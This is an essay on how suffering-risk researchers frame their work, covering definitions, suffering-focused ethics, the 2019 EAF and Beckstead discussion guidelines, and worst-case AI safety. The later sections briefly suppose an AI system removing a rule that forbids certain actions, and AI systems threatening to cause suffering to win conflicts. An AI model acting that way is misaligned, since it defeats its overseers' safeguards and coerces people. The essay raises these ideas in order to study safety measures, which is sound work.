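# How advocates present suffering risks: restraint, acceptance and openness about values

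## Suffering risks, the values behind the concern, and the choices a writer faces

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The idea developed within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, and especially among its longtermists, who hold that affecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most longtermist work has concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A much smaller group worries about futures in which civilisation survives, perhaps spreads into space, and contains an enormous number of miserable beings.

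That group has never fully agreed on how to talk about its subject. Many members choose to avoid graphic detail, describe their work as AI safety or cooperation research, and say little about the moral views that drew them to it. Others prefer to state those views at the outset.

Max Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), a talk for newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston, gives an example in which no one intends harm. Suppose engineers some day build a great many artificial minds that can suffer, and these first minds cannot communicate in written language. People could make them suffer without noticing. Philosophers dispute whether a machine could have experiences, though Daniel thinks most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle.

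A pandemic that killed everyone would end human life and all the good that later generations would have had, whereas in Daniel's example humanity carries on and may be doing very well. The precautions differ too. Disaster shelters make extinction less likely but, to a first approximation, don't affect how much suffering a surviving civilisation contains. An AI system that shut itself down by default after a thousand years (Daniel's toy case) would do little to prevent extinction, but it would cut short suffering that might otherwise last far longer.

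### The people and organisations

Much of the early thinking came from Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics, animals and artificial intelligence from a suffering-focused perspective. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he began posting essays on utilitarianism in June 2006 and renamed the collection "Essays on Reducing Suffering" in 2008. In July 2013 he ran a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would research future suffering. He helped found the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) that same month.

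FRI belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), whose founders had picked that name in order to coordinate the movement in the German-speaking countries. EAF worked from Basel and then Berlin, and ran projects in global health, animal welfare and charity fundraising before it focused on s-risks from AI. It moved to London in 2019, according to its plans for 2020. On 6 March 2020 the staff renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and stopped using the EAF brand, although the legal entities kept the old name (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The EA Forum's wiki entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*, last edited in 2023, still lists CLR as part of EAF, but CLR's own *About us* page is the better authority and dates its independence as a UK charity to the end of 2021. For most purposes, EAF's s-risk work, FRI and CLR are one continuous effort under successive names.

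The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a separate organisation, argues openly for suffering-focused ethics. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded it, as Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann* records. Baumann also wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a book introducing s-risks, and Vinding writes mainly on the ethics.

The last actor is Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in effective altruism now called Coefficient Giving, which has funded CLR. Nick Beckstead, then one of its programme officers, wrote one of the paired 2019 guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future, and EAF wrote the other.

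### How the definition has changed

Daniel's 2017 definition requires suffering that is both "severe" and cosmic in scale, far more than has occurred in Earth's whole history. Because the comparison is with the past, anyone can apply it without a view about the rest of the future. An astronomical number of mild headaches would not count, because they are not severe. The Alignment Forum wiki uses almost the same wording, with "intense" for "severe".

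The 2017 wording leaves out everything else that the future might contain. Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risk, but he conceded that the fit is imperfect. If a universe were one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, somebody who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. In that case, an s-risk would have come true without an existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) offers a starker case, a future with 10^35 happy individuals in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. That is one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones, or fewer than one expected on a planet with Earth's present population.

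This case caused trouble in late 2018, when the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) set up a fund for s-risk work and described its mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. In the comments on *Launching the EAF Fund*, a reader quoted the numbers and objected that such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome", hardly a worst case. One of the fund's three managers agreed that the two terms should not be equated, and EAF changed the mission to "the worst s-risks". He added that the organisation was already considering a narrower definition of "s-risk", which would cover only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected future suffering.

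Expected suffering here means the amount of suffering in a scenario multiplied by its probability. The narrower meaning therefore excludes both the pocket of misery in a flourishing galaxy and horrors so improbable that they add almost nothing to the total. It depends on the manager's stated assumption that expected suffering is concentrated in a small tail of very bad scenarios. If it were spread evenly over hundreds of scenarios, nothing would meet the definition, because no small group would contain most of the expected suffering.

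The wording that CLR eventually adopted resembles this proposal. It defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. A further note restricts the comparison to suffering that people's actions can affect. The definition no longer uses the word "severe" or compares the suffering with what has occurred in Earth's history. A catastrophe could therefore exceed all past suffering many times over and still fall outside the term if people expected far worse from other sources.

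Another commenter on the fund's announcement found two problems with this. The expected total already includes an event that is almost certain to happen and would cause tremendous suffering, so on one reading the event adds almost nothing and is not an s-risk, which seems absurd. Comparing the future with the event to the future without it solves this problem but not the second one. If an event would cause 100 units of suffering and the expected total is 200, the event counts as an s-risk. If researchers then come to think some unrelated disaster is much more likely, and the expected total rises to 100,000, the event is no longer an s-risk, though nothing about it has changed.

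These objections, or at least the commenter's second one, seem logically right to me, but they matter less in practice than the complaint about the happy galaxy. A definition that changes with the estimates would be awkward in a dictionary, but it is natural for a group deciding what to work on. It is less helpful to outsiders, who cannot tell from it how bad an s-risk would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk's own introduction, *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, refers more simply to futures in which "large numbers of future beings undergo intense involuntary suffering". This wording brings back intensity, adds that the victims have not consented, and leaves the scale vague.

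### Suffering-focused ethics, and how much it takes to worry

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness, in some or all cases. These views vary considerably in strength, and the one CLR states is relatively mild. It holds that suffering, and extreme suffering in particular, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", as part of a "commonsensical value pluralism" in which other things matter too.

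Negative utilitarianism is the strictest well-known view in this family. It holds that the right act is the one that minimises suffering, and that happiness does not count at all. A universe with nobody in it is therefore better than any universe with some suffering, however good the lives in it otherwise are. Few people accept that conclusion, and s-risks are a delicate subject in large part because people suspect that everyone who works on them must accept it.

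The Center on Long-Term Risk article describes the differences of degree with a "normative exchange rate", which is how much happiness it takes, by a person's own values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If the rate is r, a future is worth its happiness minus r times its suffering.

Say that Ingrid's rate is 2 and Paul's is 100, and give them two futures to rank. The large future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. The small one holds 200 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Ingrid values the large future at 960 and the small one at 198, so she wants the large one. Paul values the large future at minus 1,000 and the small one at 100. He wants the small one, and he would even prefer an empty universe to the large one. The two of them agree about every fact. (The ranking flips at a rate of about 42.)

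If someone finds a way to reduce the suffering in the large future from 20 units to 5 without changing the happiness, Ingrid's figure rises to 990 and Paul's to 500, and both now rank the large future first. A strict negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would still choose the small future but would agree that the large one had improved.

Colleagues disagree about this. The reader of the fund's announcement asked whether its managers thought extinction was better than a future with 10^25 unhappy minds and vastly more happy ones. The manager who replied said he did, but that his colleague Jonas, EAF's co-executive director, would call the populated future vastly better. He also said his view would not affect grants, because the managers wanted to avoid anything weakly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others.

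So someone with an exchange rate like Ingrid's can work on s-risks. Nearly every moral view treats suffering as bad, other things being equal, and the question is only whether preventing it on this scale deserves effort that could go elsewhere. EAF told prospective donors that they might give to the fund because they had a strong moral focus on suffering, were pessimistic about the long-term future, or thought s-risks were neglected. Only the first reason requires unusual moral views.

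Future pessimism is the belief that the future will probably contain more disvalue than value. People can hold suffering-focused values without being pessimistic in this sense, and can be pessimistic without holding those values. The 2016 article argues for prioritising s-risks from a suffering-focused perspective, yet says the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering if the two are weighed equally. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. The article calls this far too high, given how little anyone knows about the distant future and how readily people believe what they would like to be true.

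There is also a practical argument for focusing on suffering risks. Creating a future full of happiness and free of serious suffering requires getting almost everything right, whereas avoiding the worst classes of outcome may be easier. A person who is unsure which moral view is correct also has reason to give suffering-focused views some weight.

Daniel warned his audience against reasoning that s-risks are the worst risks and therefore the ones to work on. The choice also depends on probability, tractability (how far effort can change the outcome) and neglectedness (how few people are already trying). If nobody could do anything about s-risks, even a negative utilitarian should work on something else.

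### Three choices and three fears

Anyone who writes about s-risks has to decide how much to describe. In a single talk, Daniel described one case in detail and another only briefly. He opened with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by putting her through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds of his own time. Later he gave three sentences to artificial minds that cannot report their suffering.

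Writers also have to choose a label. "S-risk" refers to the suffering itself, at least for readers who know what the letter stands for. "Worst-case AI safety" refers to the failures to prevent, and "cooperation research" to one way of preventing them, since AI systems in conflict might threaten to cause suffering to get what they want. EAF considered the name "S-risk Fund" but rejected it because it would make raising money harder among people new to the ideas, such as professional poker players. A commenter replied that donors ought to be able to tell from a fund's name what it is for. When FRI's staff looked for a new name, they decided to put "suffering" in the tagline and mission statement rather than the name, because they had found that academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. CLR now states its goal as addressing "worst-case risks"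 from advanced AI and lists reducing involuntary suffering under its values.

The remaining choice is how much to say about those values. A writer can argue for suffering-focused ethics, mention it briefly, or rely only on premises that nearly everybody shares. EAF moved away from arguing for it. After feedback from other longtermists, it decided to do less public moral advocacy, meaning attempts to change people's values, and more research on preventing s-risks. It encouraged like-minded people outside the organisation to do the same.

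Advocates are cautious because of three fears. One is that they will alienate readers, who may find the subject too strange to take seriously or think its advocates would welcome extinction. Daniel acknowledged that the subject can seem strange, but said that ten years earlier most people had ridiculed worries about superintelligent AI.

Another is despair. People who spend their days thinking about vast suffering often lose motivation, according to the 2016 article, and some may become depressed.

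The third is sensationalism. A vivid scenario can be mistaken for a prediction, or make a sober argument look like a horror story. As soon as he had finished with the *Black Mirror* scene, Daniel told his listeners that it was fiction and virtually certain never to happen.

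## The case for careful framing: the 2019 guidelines

Readers who recoil from s-risks or despair over them do little harm to others. In 2019, EAF's managers were more worried that a reader might agree with them, decide that the world would be better off without a future, and try to bring that about. They wrote guidelines for discussing s-risks in public, largely to make this less likely. Beckstead wrote a counterpart for longtermists who mainly work on extinction risk.

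### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) name three beliefs and call the combination NNT, after the beliefs' initials. *Negative future* is pessimism about the future of civilisation on its present course. *Naive consequentialist unilateralism* is the belief that a person should always maximise expected value from her own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules of conduct and the views of almost everyone else. *Taking ideas seriously* means taking one's explicit beliefs literally and looking for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

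None of these beliefs is very alarming alone. A pessimist who respects other people's wishes may write gloomy essays, and an optimist who takes ideas seriously may give away half her salary. Someone who holds all three has a reason to want civilisation to end, is willing to act alone, and follows arguments wherever they lead. The authors accept that even this person might not do anything harmful, since that also depends on their other beliefs, but they think the risk is much greater.

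As an invented example, suppose that 20,000 people read about s-risks, that one in ten takes ideas seriously in this sense, and that one in a hundred of those is a naive unilateralist. That leaves 20 people. If 5 per cent of them become pessimists, one person has all three traits. If gloomier writing raises the share to 20 per cent, four people do. Because the shares are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total.

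Advocates could therefore argue against unilateralism and leave pessimism alone. EAF already discouraged unilateralism, but the authors expected some people to adopt it anyway. They did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, because doing so is a core idea of effective altruism. That left pessimism, which their own work on s-risks might spread, so they decided to advocate it less while continuing to argue against unilateralism.

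The arithmetic is correct, but reducing each belief has different downsides. Hardly anyone loses by ceasing to be a naive unilateralist, but pessimism may be correct, and if it is, people who never hear the case for it could be wrong about something important. The guidelines also give no estimate of how many people hold all three beliefs, and their authors knew of no specific instance of wrongful aggression. Their case depends on how terrible a single instance would be, and on their judgement that writers can reduce the risk "often at low cost".

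### Three grounds for restraint

Vollmer and colleagues first consider the harm that promoting the NNT beliefs could do, as judged by other people's values. Most effective altruists who work on the long-term future want it to be as good as possible, and a person with the NNT beliefs might obstruct them. Promoting even parts of the combination would therefore be uncooperative. Vollmer and colleagues support this with common sense, Kantian ethics, the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit and decision theory. They also mention "multiverse-wide superrationality", the idea that helping others by their own values makes it more likely that similar reasoners elsewhere in the universe will do the same for you. The case against sabotage does not depend on this last argument. In a footnote, they decline to say whether moral advocacy in general is uncooperative, and limit their concern to harmful acts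 by people who hold all three beliefs.

The next argument is meant to persuade even a strict negative utilitarian who doesn't care about anyone's hopes for a flourishing future. The authors argue that an attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. They don't explain how, but a catastrophe that killed most people might leave a harsher and less cooperative society to develop the same technologies. They are more specific about the harm to their own group. Others would exclude them from the most valuable networks and from work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and it would be much harder to recruit talented people and large donors. They add that any future work would be impossible if they became "a despised group".

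This reason is a better reply to a determined pessimist than the first, because he can accept it by changing his forecast without changing his values. It is less persuasive to a peaceful pessimist. If Paul, who weighs suffering a hundred times as heavily as happiness, writes an essay that explains why the future looks bad to him and condemns violence, the essay can harm the cause only through readers who ignore the condemnation or colleagues who distrust him for his pessimism.

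The remaining reason for careful framing is collaboration. EAF was the main group within effective altruism that advocated reducing suffering, so it was well placed to set norms. In return for careful communication, it expected regular joint research retreats with leading alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. The guidelines acknowledge that this exchange depends on reciprocation, but argue that many of the recommendations would be worth following even without it, because they also protect the group's reputation and help it attract people and money.

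### The four recommendations

EAF wanted writers to apply the guidelines to everything they said in public, from social media posts and meetups to books and scholarly papers, and to follow their intent rather than their exact wording when in doubt.

The 2019 guidelines advise writers to minimise the likelihood that people contemplate causing extinction. Writers should ask whether somebody could come away thinking that extinction, or disrupting efforts to prevent it, might be a good idea. They should also consider that people may repeat an idea badly until it turns into something worse. Content is riskiest when it presents such acts as praiseworthy, draws attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggests methods. If such content is the core of a text, the guidelines encourage the writer to reconsider publishing it. If a reader could merely infer it, they encourage the writer to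 find ways of making that less likely.

The 2019 guidelines also recommend, as a general rule, writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". According to the guidelines, this should do about as much good with fewer drawbacks, since many articles on the theoretical questions already exist. Writers who still want to discuss these questions can send researchers a private document, as EAF had done with some success.

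The guidelines link here to published philosophy, including Thomas Metzinger's essay on a benevolent AI that concludes it would be kindest for humanity not to exist, and Simon Knutsson's paper *The World Destruction Argument*. The recommendation therefore covers not only manifestos but also arguments that philosophers make to test moral theories.

**Discuss the views in a balanced way.** This is for people who are still "set on" discussing the fundamental questions despite the first recommendation. They should "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept them. The suggested sources on values are Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future, work by Theron Pummer and Carl Shulman, and several texts on moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral view is right).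 Those on facts are Paul Christiano and Ben West, who give reasons to expect a good future.

The authors acknowledge that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering believe, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive. The best case for prioritising s-risks therefore needs fairly strong moral assumptions, or the claim that others neglect the problem. If that is right, a writer who predicts a miserable future and leaves out her moral assumptions both frightens her readers and misleads them about the facts.

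When discussing near-term suffering, the authors suggest talking about quality of life or saying that everyone agrees suffering is bad, rather than referring explicitly to suffering-focused views. They think this may be both more cooperative and convincing. This is their clearest advice against naming a moral view. Elsewhere under the same heading, they ask writers to present other views alongside their own.

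The honesty rule applies here too. EAF does not ask anyone to lie or distort their views, a writer can cite an opposing argument without endorsing it, and honesty should take priority when it cannot be reconciled with cooperation. The rule clearly forbids false statements, but it is less clear what it requires of someone who follows the first recommendation and says nothing about the future overall. That person has said nothing false, so they may never notice a conflict between honesty and cooperation.

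The authors advised writers to promote cooperation and compromise by linking to work on moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. They also suggested acknowledging that reducing extinction risks and ensuring a flourishing future are other ways to shape the long term positively. They expected this courtesy to encourage other longtermists to write more about practical ways of reducing s-risks.

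The authors advise writers to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, because graphic passages might provoke rash emotional decisions and give a distorted idea of how likely the outcomes are. They cite no evidence for either effect. They accept that such passages can be important for showing how bad an experience is, but ask writers to use them only where they are integral to the main point, and with caveats. They give the same advice about dystopian futures.

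A checklist summarizes this advice. Before writing, an author should ask whether a piece on practical measures would achieve most of the benefit, and whether existing texts already make the point. She might also try an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree write a piece together. Before publishing, she should ask for comments from people with different views, and perhaps from Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor, two of the guidelines' four authors.

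The checklist also includes the instruction to "model your least sophisticated reader" and consider whether that reader could come away thinking that the future is more negative than the writer believes, or that increasing extinction risk might be right. The second question is a safety check. The first checks accuracy in only one direction, since it doesn't ask writers to consider whether the reader might think the future is better than they believe. That mistake is more likely when a pessimist follows the first recommendation.

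### Beckstead's counterpart

The other half of the arrangement applies to people who already thought the future was worth having. Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, wrote mainly for effective altruist organisations that discuss longtermism, and asked them to pay more attention to suffering-focused colleagues. The endorsers he listed were the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy, and the researchers Nick Bostrom, Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman.

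| | Vollmer and colleagues | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | People who discuss the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective | Longtermist organisations and authors in effective altruism |
| What to mention | Practical ways to reduce s-risks; the best opposing arguments and their wide acceptance; other ways to improve the future | The chance that a surviving civilisation contains great suffering; goals other than preventing extinction; assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
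| What to soften or omit | Claims that the future will be bad overall; anything that makes extinction attractive; graphic detail the argument doesn't need | Any impression that longtermism is only about extinction, or that survival guarantees a near-perfect future |
| What to cite | Optimists about the future, defenders of other values, work on moral uncertainty | Work on moral uncertainty, moral trade and the dangers of acting alone |
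| When cooperation and truth conflict | Side with honesty | Side with promoting the truth |
| Endorsers | None listed; EAF and its research institute issued the text as their own | Five organisations and four individuals |

Beckstead put in bold one item that mattered especially to EAF, a recommendation that writers highlight, where appropriate, ideas for mitigating astronomical harms, such as approaches to AI alignment that aim above all at reducing harm. He attached three conditions: the writer should find doing so comfortable and plausibly helpful, the audience should be receptive to unusual ideas, and the writer should follow EAF's guidelines. So the concession EAF valued most did not cover introductory material for a general audience.

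He was more specific than EAF about honesty. He thought it would be counterproductive for writers to treat ideas as more plausible than they believed them to be, discuss hypotheses they found too implausible to merit it, cite work that didn't deserve it, or support proposals they found unpromising. In a footnote he suggested that writers who had gone out of their way to raise an issue could ease apparent conflicts by being clear about why. A suffering-focused author could do the same by explaining that she cites the optimists partly at her colleagues' request, though Vollmer and colleagues don't suggest this.

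The two sets of guidelines differ most in what writers must withhold to follow them. Writers can follow nearly all of Beckstead's advice by adding sentences. EAF also asks for added sentences, but it generally advises writers to leave out a whole subject. A commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 called the trade "a bit asymmetric" for a similar reason.

Both documents also refer writers to Bostrom's work on the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each take some drastic step alone, and nine correctly judge that it would do harm. The tenth, who has made the worst mistake, acts. Anyone who is alone in favouring a drastic step should suspect her own judgement. The argument strongly supports restraint in action and in publishing dangerous methods, but it applies much less to publishing an opinion that the other nine can read and criticise.

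The two texts use almost the same wording on violence. Both say that anyone who commits or advocates severe acts of violence that plainly breach common-sense ethics is unwelcome in the community. In Beckstead's examples, this rule covers robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause, but not a charity director lying to donors, because the lie is not violent. Beckstead adds that many acts the rule does not cover are still wrong and that the community should heavily discourage them. Both texts ask readers to report people who advocate such violence, and to tell a named person when somebody is seriously discussing it.

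### A pessimistic sentence, revised

In a hypothetical example, Paul, from the previous section, expects a future with 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. He writes, "The future will probably be worse than nothing, with countless digital minds screaming where nobody can hear them."

Under the first recommendation, Paul drops the overall verdict and makes a practical proposal: "AI developers could reduce the risk of vast suffering by testing digital minds for sentience before running them in large numbers." Readers can discuss this proposal, Ingrid could endorse it as readily as Paul, and even his least sophisticated reader will find no hint that ending the world would help. But nobody can tell from this sentence whether Paul expects a wonderful future or a terrible one, so readers who think he is wrong about the future can't argue with his view.

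If Paul insists on keeping his verdict, he can follow the second recommendation and write, "I think the future will probably be worse than nothing. I expect far more happiness than suffering if the two are weighed equally, but I give suffering a hundred times the weight. Many effective altruists reject that weighting." This is much more informative than his first attempt, which sounded like a forecast and hid the fact that all of his pessimism comes from his values, because the future he expects would score plus 980 at equal weights. The new version is less forceful, and its last sentence may lead readers to discount his view without considering it.

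The third recommendation is to acknowledge that reducing extinction risks is another way of shaping the future positively. Paul can't sincerely write that, because he would prefer an empty universe to the one he expects. The honesty rule applies, so he settles for, "Many of them work to prevent extinction, and I would rather cooperate with them than obstruct them." Unlike the original, this tells readers who share his values how he thinks they should behave, but it leaves somewhat unclear whether he hopes his colleagues succeed.

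Finally, he applies the fourth recommendation to the screaming minds, which become "digital minds that might suffer severely without anyone noticing, which is one possibility among many". This no longer reads like a prediction, but it also no longer conveys what severe suffering is, and someone who has never thought about it may picture a bad headache.

The full revision runs:

> I expect the future to contain far more happiness than suffering, but I give suffering a hundred times the weight, so I think the future will probably be worse than nothing. I worry, for example, that digital minds might suffer severely without anyone noticing, though this is one possibility among many. Many effective altruists reject my weighting, and many work to prevent extinction. I would rather cooperate with them than obstruct them. We could all support testing digital minds for sentience before running them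 in large numbers.

The last three recommendations keep Paul's view and make it easier for readers to understand. The first, which is the one EAF recommends in general, leaves it out. People who call the guidelines a request for nuance can therefore quote them accurately, and so can people who call them a request for silence.

### Private circulation, publication and the missing reassessment

According to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), longtermists working on existential risk and those working on s-risks had collaborated little until 2018, despite overlapping philosophical views and a shared concern with AI. EAF thought its research had attracted less engagement as a result. The guidelines were part of an effort to increase collaboration. EAF wrote the first version of its guidelines in March 2019. Beckstead wrote his in response and last updated them on 3 July.

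Neither side published its guidelines at first. EAF sent its text to the most active authors on the subject and asked them to check with Stefan Torges, one of its directors, before passing it on. Beckstead shared his with staff at the endorsing organisations and a handful of other writers, and said he did not intend to publish it.

On 18 July, Torges showed both documents to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy who had worked as a researcher at EAF's institute, FRI. Knutsson (2019) understood from their conversation that the EAF guidelines were binding on people EAF employed or funded, and that EAF also meant them for independent researchers and university staff like himself. He objected, asked FRI to remove him from its website, and in October published an essay that criticised the arrangement and quoted from both documents.

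The current version dates from 10 September, and Knutsson gathered that EAF had revised it after his criticism. He suspected that the July version had been blunter, perhaps urging writers to "strongly consider" citing certain texts, but he no longer had access to it. Knutsson (2019) reports that he asked Torges for the earlier text and that Torges replied he couldn't share further information. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the wording changed, and the measured tone of the September version is weak evidence of what authors received in July.

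EAF decided to publish its guidelines in December 2019, after some community members said that they should be transparent. In its plans for 2020, it listed "feedback and transparency" for the guidelines among its mistakes. It thought it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner, and it said some people in its network were dissatisfied with the outcome. These mistakes concerned process, and EAF did not retract any recommendation. The author of the plans reported in the comments that feedback from community members had been largely positive, but this is weaker evidence because EAF had not collected feedback very systematically.

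He also promised that EAF would reassess the guidelines' benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020, ask for feedback again, and adjust the guidelines or, in the worst case, discontinue them.

At the end of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which EAF's s-risk work had become, postponed the evaluation "by a few months". Vollmer, the guidelines' contact for requests for comments and reports of violence, had left the staff that June. A year later, the Center's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* reported that staff had talked to people at Open Philanthropy and extended their commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. Staff had been unable to devote as many resources to the project as they wanted, and planned "a more thorough effort" for 2022.

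The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) contains no account of that effort, and the review of 2023 by Jesse Clifton, by then the executive director, does not mention the guidelines. The organisation consulted its partner and renewed the commitment, so it didn't simply forget. But it reported no assessment of benefits and drawbacks, no second round of feedback, and no decision about what to do after 2022. Lack of capacity is a plausible reason, since the 2022 review describes a funding shortfall, voluntary pay cuts and too few staff.

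The 2019 guidelines steered writers away from pessimism and towards practical ways of reducing s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later raised a different concern, which applies even to writers who are optimistic about the future. In a footnote to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, staff wrote that they considered raising the salience of s-risks "potentially harmful", and that much of their research therefore remained unpublished, including some of the practical research. They repeated this a year later, adding that they were "careful in how we communicate about s-risks" and so had limited tools for outreach.

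The footnote does not explain how the harm would come about, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) acknowledged that this restraint had drawbacks. In its 2022 review, CLR expected its community's growth to stagnate at a low rate without some form of mass outreach among effective altruists, and planned to investigate which kind would help. Clifton reported that most of the 2023 work on how AI systems might commit themselves to destructive conflict was not public, and that the priority for at least the first half of 2024 was to turn internal progress into shareable research. In its *2025 Plans*, CLR assigned most of its research effort to an "externally legible" programme of experiments on language models, and set out to build working relationships with AI companies, safety researchers and the AI Safety Institutes.

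## The case that the technical labels describe the work accurately

CLR's 2025 plans, which include experiments on language models and contacts at AI companies, resemble the work of many other AI safety groups. One view is that "worst-case AI safety" and "cooperation research" are good names for this work, though a suspicious reader could see the resemblance as camouflage for a moral campaign. The argument for the names is that a label should tell people what researchers do, and their reasons are a separate matter, especially if people with quite different values would also want the work done. It is harder to show that such people would want it than to show that the names fit the projects.

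### Worst-case AI safety

Lukas Gloor, who later co-wrote EAF's guidelines, proposed this kind of work under a blunter name in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016). The paper lists what has to go right before advanced AI can bring about a utopia. The right people must build the first system to gain a decisive lead, have a satisfactory account of good values, and know how to instil them. They may also have to solve open problems in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. A mistake anywhere could ruin the outcome, but ruined outcomes differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Gloor suggested that some people should work on avoiding the worst outcomes while others aimed for the best.

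He sorted bad outcomes by how much control the builders had over the system. Builders with full control might give it values that ignore animals and artificial minds, or that favour punishing outsiders. In a "near miss", well-meaning builders try to specify good lives for humanlike beings, get the conditions wrong, and end up with a system that fills space with miserable creatures. A system that nobody controls probably has goals unrelated to sentient beings, but it might create suffering as a by-product, for instance by running detailed simulations of evolution to learn about other civilisations.

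This last case shows how Gloor's proposal differs from ordinary work on alignment. If two uncontrolled systems would each kill everyone, someone who only wants humanity to survive has no reason to care which takes over, but Gloor would still prefer the one likely to cause less suffering. He compared a system that maximises the number of paperclips with one that only protects a single paperclip. The maximiser can turn all matter into paperclips, so it may spare little for simulations. The protector has no other use for its resources, and could run vast numbers of simulations to anticipate threats to its paperclip. Gloor therefore thought that the protector might cause more suffering. A system that only sought its own reward signal would resemble the protector, so safety work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) looked particularly promising to him.

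Tobias Baumann, the co-founder of CRS, popularised the name "worst-case AI safety", which is milder than "suffering-focused AI safety", a name others had used for the same idea. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* defines it as AI safety focused on reducing s-risks. Baumann asks how to design a system that reliably avoids s-risks, rather than how to align one with human values. A system could meet either standard and fail the other. For example, an obedient system might serve owners who are indifferent to suffering. He wants to prevent advanced AI from creating suffering as a means to other ends, and to prevent conflicts among AI systems, or between them and people, from escalating disastrously.

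He also distinguishes worst-case safety from "fail-safe" measures, which limit the damage when alignment fails. A perfectly aligned system could still get into a disastrous conflict, so it includes precautions for systems that work as intended.

The two names cover the same projects, but only the older one indicates what makes an outcome the worst. Most people would agree that a universe of tormented minds is worse than an empty one. "Worst-case" fits less well when "s-risk" includes misery in one small part of a flourishing galaxy, which is why EAF had to reword its fund's mission in 2018. It is a fair description under the narrower definition that CLR later adopted.

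### Baumann's three arguments

Baumann uses the criteria Daniel gave his audience in 2017. On importance, he assumes that advanced AI will transform the long-term future and asks whether altruists should then prefer alignment or worst-case safety. He calls this "mainly a normative question". People with suffering-focused values will tend to choose worst-case safety, while those who place great value on utopian outcomes will tend to choose alignment. This large concession does not make the name inaccurate, but it means that those who rank the work first will mostly hold particular moral views.

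Baumann's argument from tractability, that avoiding the worst is easier than getting everything right, depends less on values. Keeping a car out of a ravine is easier than driving it to a particular address, but only if the steering works. He accepts that the main difficulty may be getting any reliable guarantee about how advanced AI will behave. In that case, research on avoiding the worst and research on getting everything right face the same obstacle.

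Few people worked on worst-case safety when he wrote, and he expected it to stay neglected. Companies have a commercial reason to build AI that does what its users want, but he saw no comparable reason for them to pay for precautions against s-risks. This seems to conflict with Gloor's claim that virtually all value systems would find fail-safe measures positive or "at worst 'unobjectionable'". Both can be true if nearly everybody would welcome the precautions but hardly anybody would pay for them, though that support would be weak.

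Baumann also thought it would be a "striking coincidence" if work on alignment happened to be the best way to reduce s-risks. A commenter replied that such coincidences are common in computer science, where the same search algorithms answer unrelated queries. Gloor, also in the comments, agreed that if most of the expected harm came from plainly misaligned AI, people worried about s-risks should work on the top priorities in alignment, but he thought the worst failures would come from alignment that mostly succeeded. Baumann was less sure, because a completely misaligned system could also create suffering incidentally or fight with other systems. So the case for a separate field depends partly on which kind of failure would cause the most harm, a question its two main proponents answered differently.

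### One measure: a backup goal

Baumann described several concrete measures in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, and warned that many, perhaps all, might be infeasible. One is a backup utility function, an idea he credits to the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the system acts to make that number as high as it can. With a backup, the system pursues its main goal as long as that goal passes some test, and otherwise switches to a simpler, more cautious goal.

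Engineers could instead add a separate rule that forbids certain actions, but the rule would get in the way of the system's goal, so a capable system would have a reason to remove it. If the condition is part of the goal, the system may not have that reason.

The backup could be risk-averse, which would favour compromise over conflict. Suppose two systems dispute 100 units of resources, and each can accept half or fight for everything at even odds. A system that values resources in proportion to their quantity rates both options at 50, so only the losses from fighting would deter it. A system that values them by their square root rates half at about 7.1 and the fight, with its even chance of 10 or nothing, at 5, so it would compromise even if fighting caused no losses.

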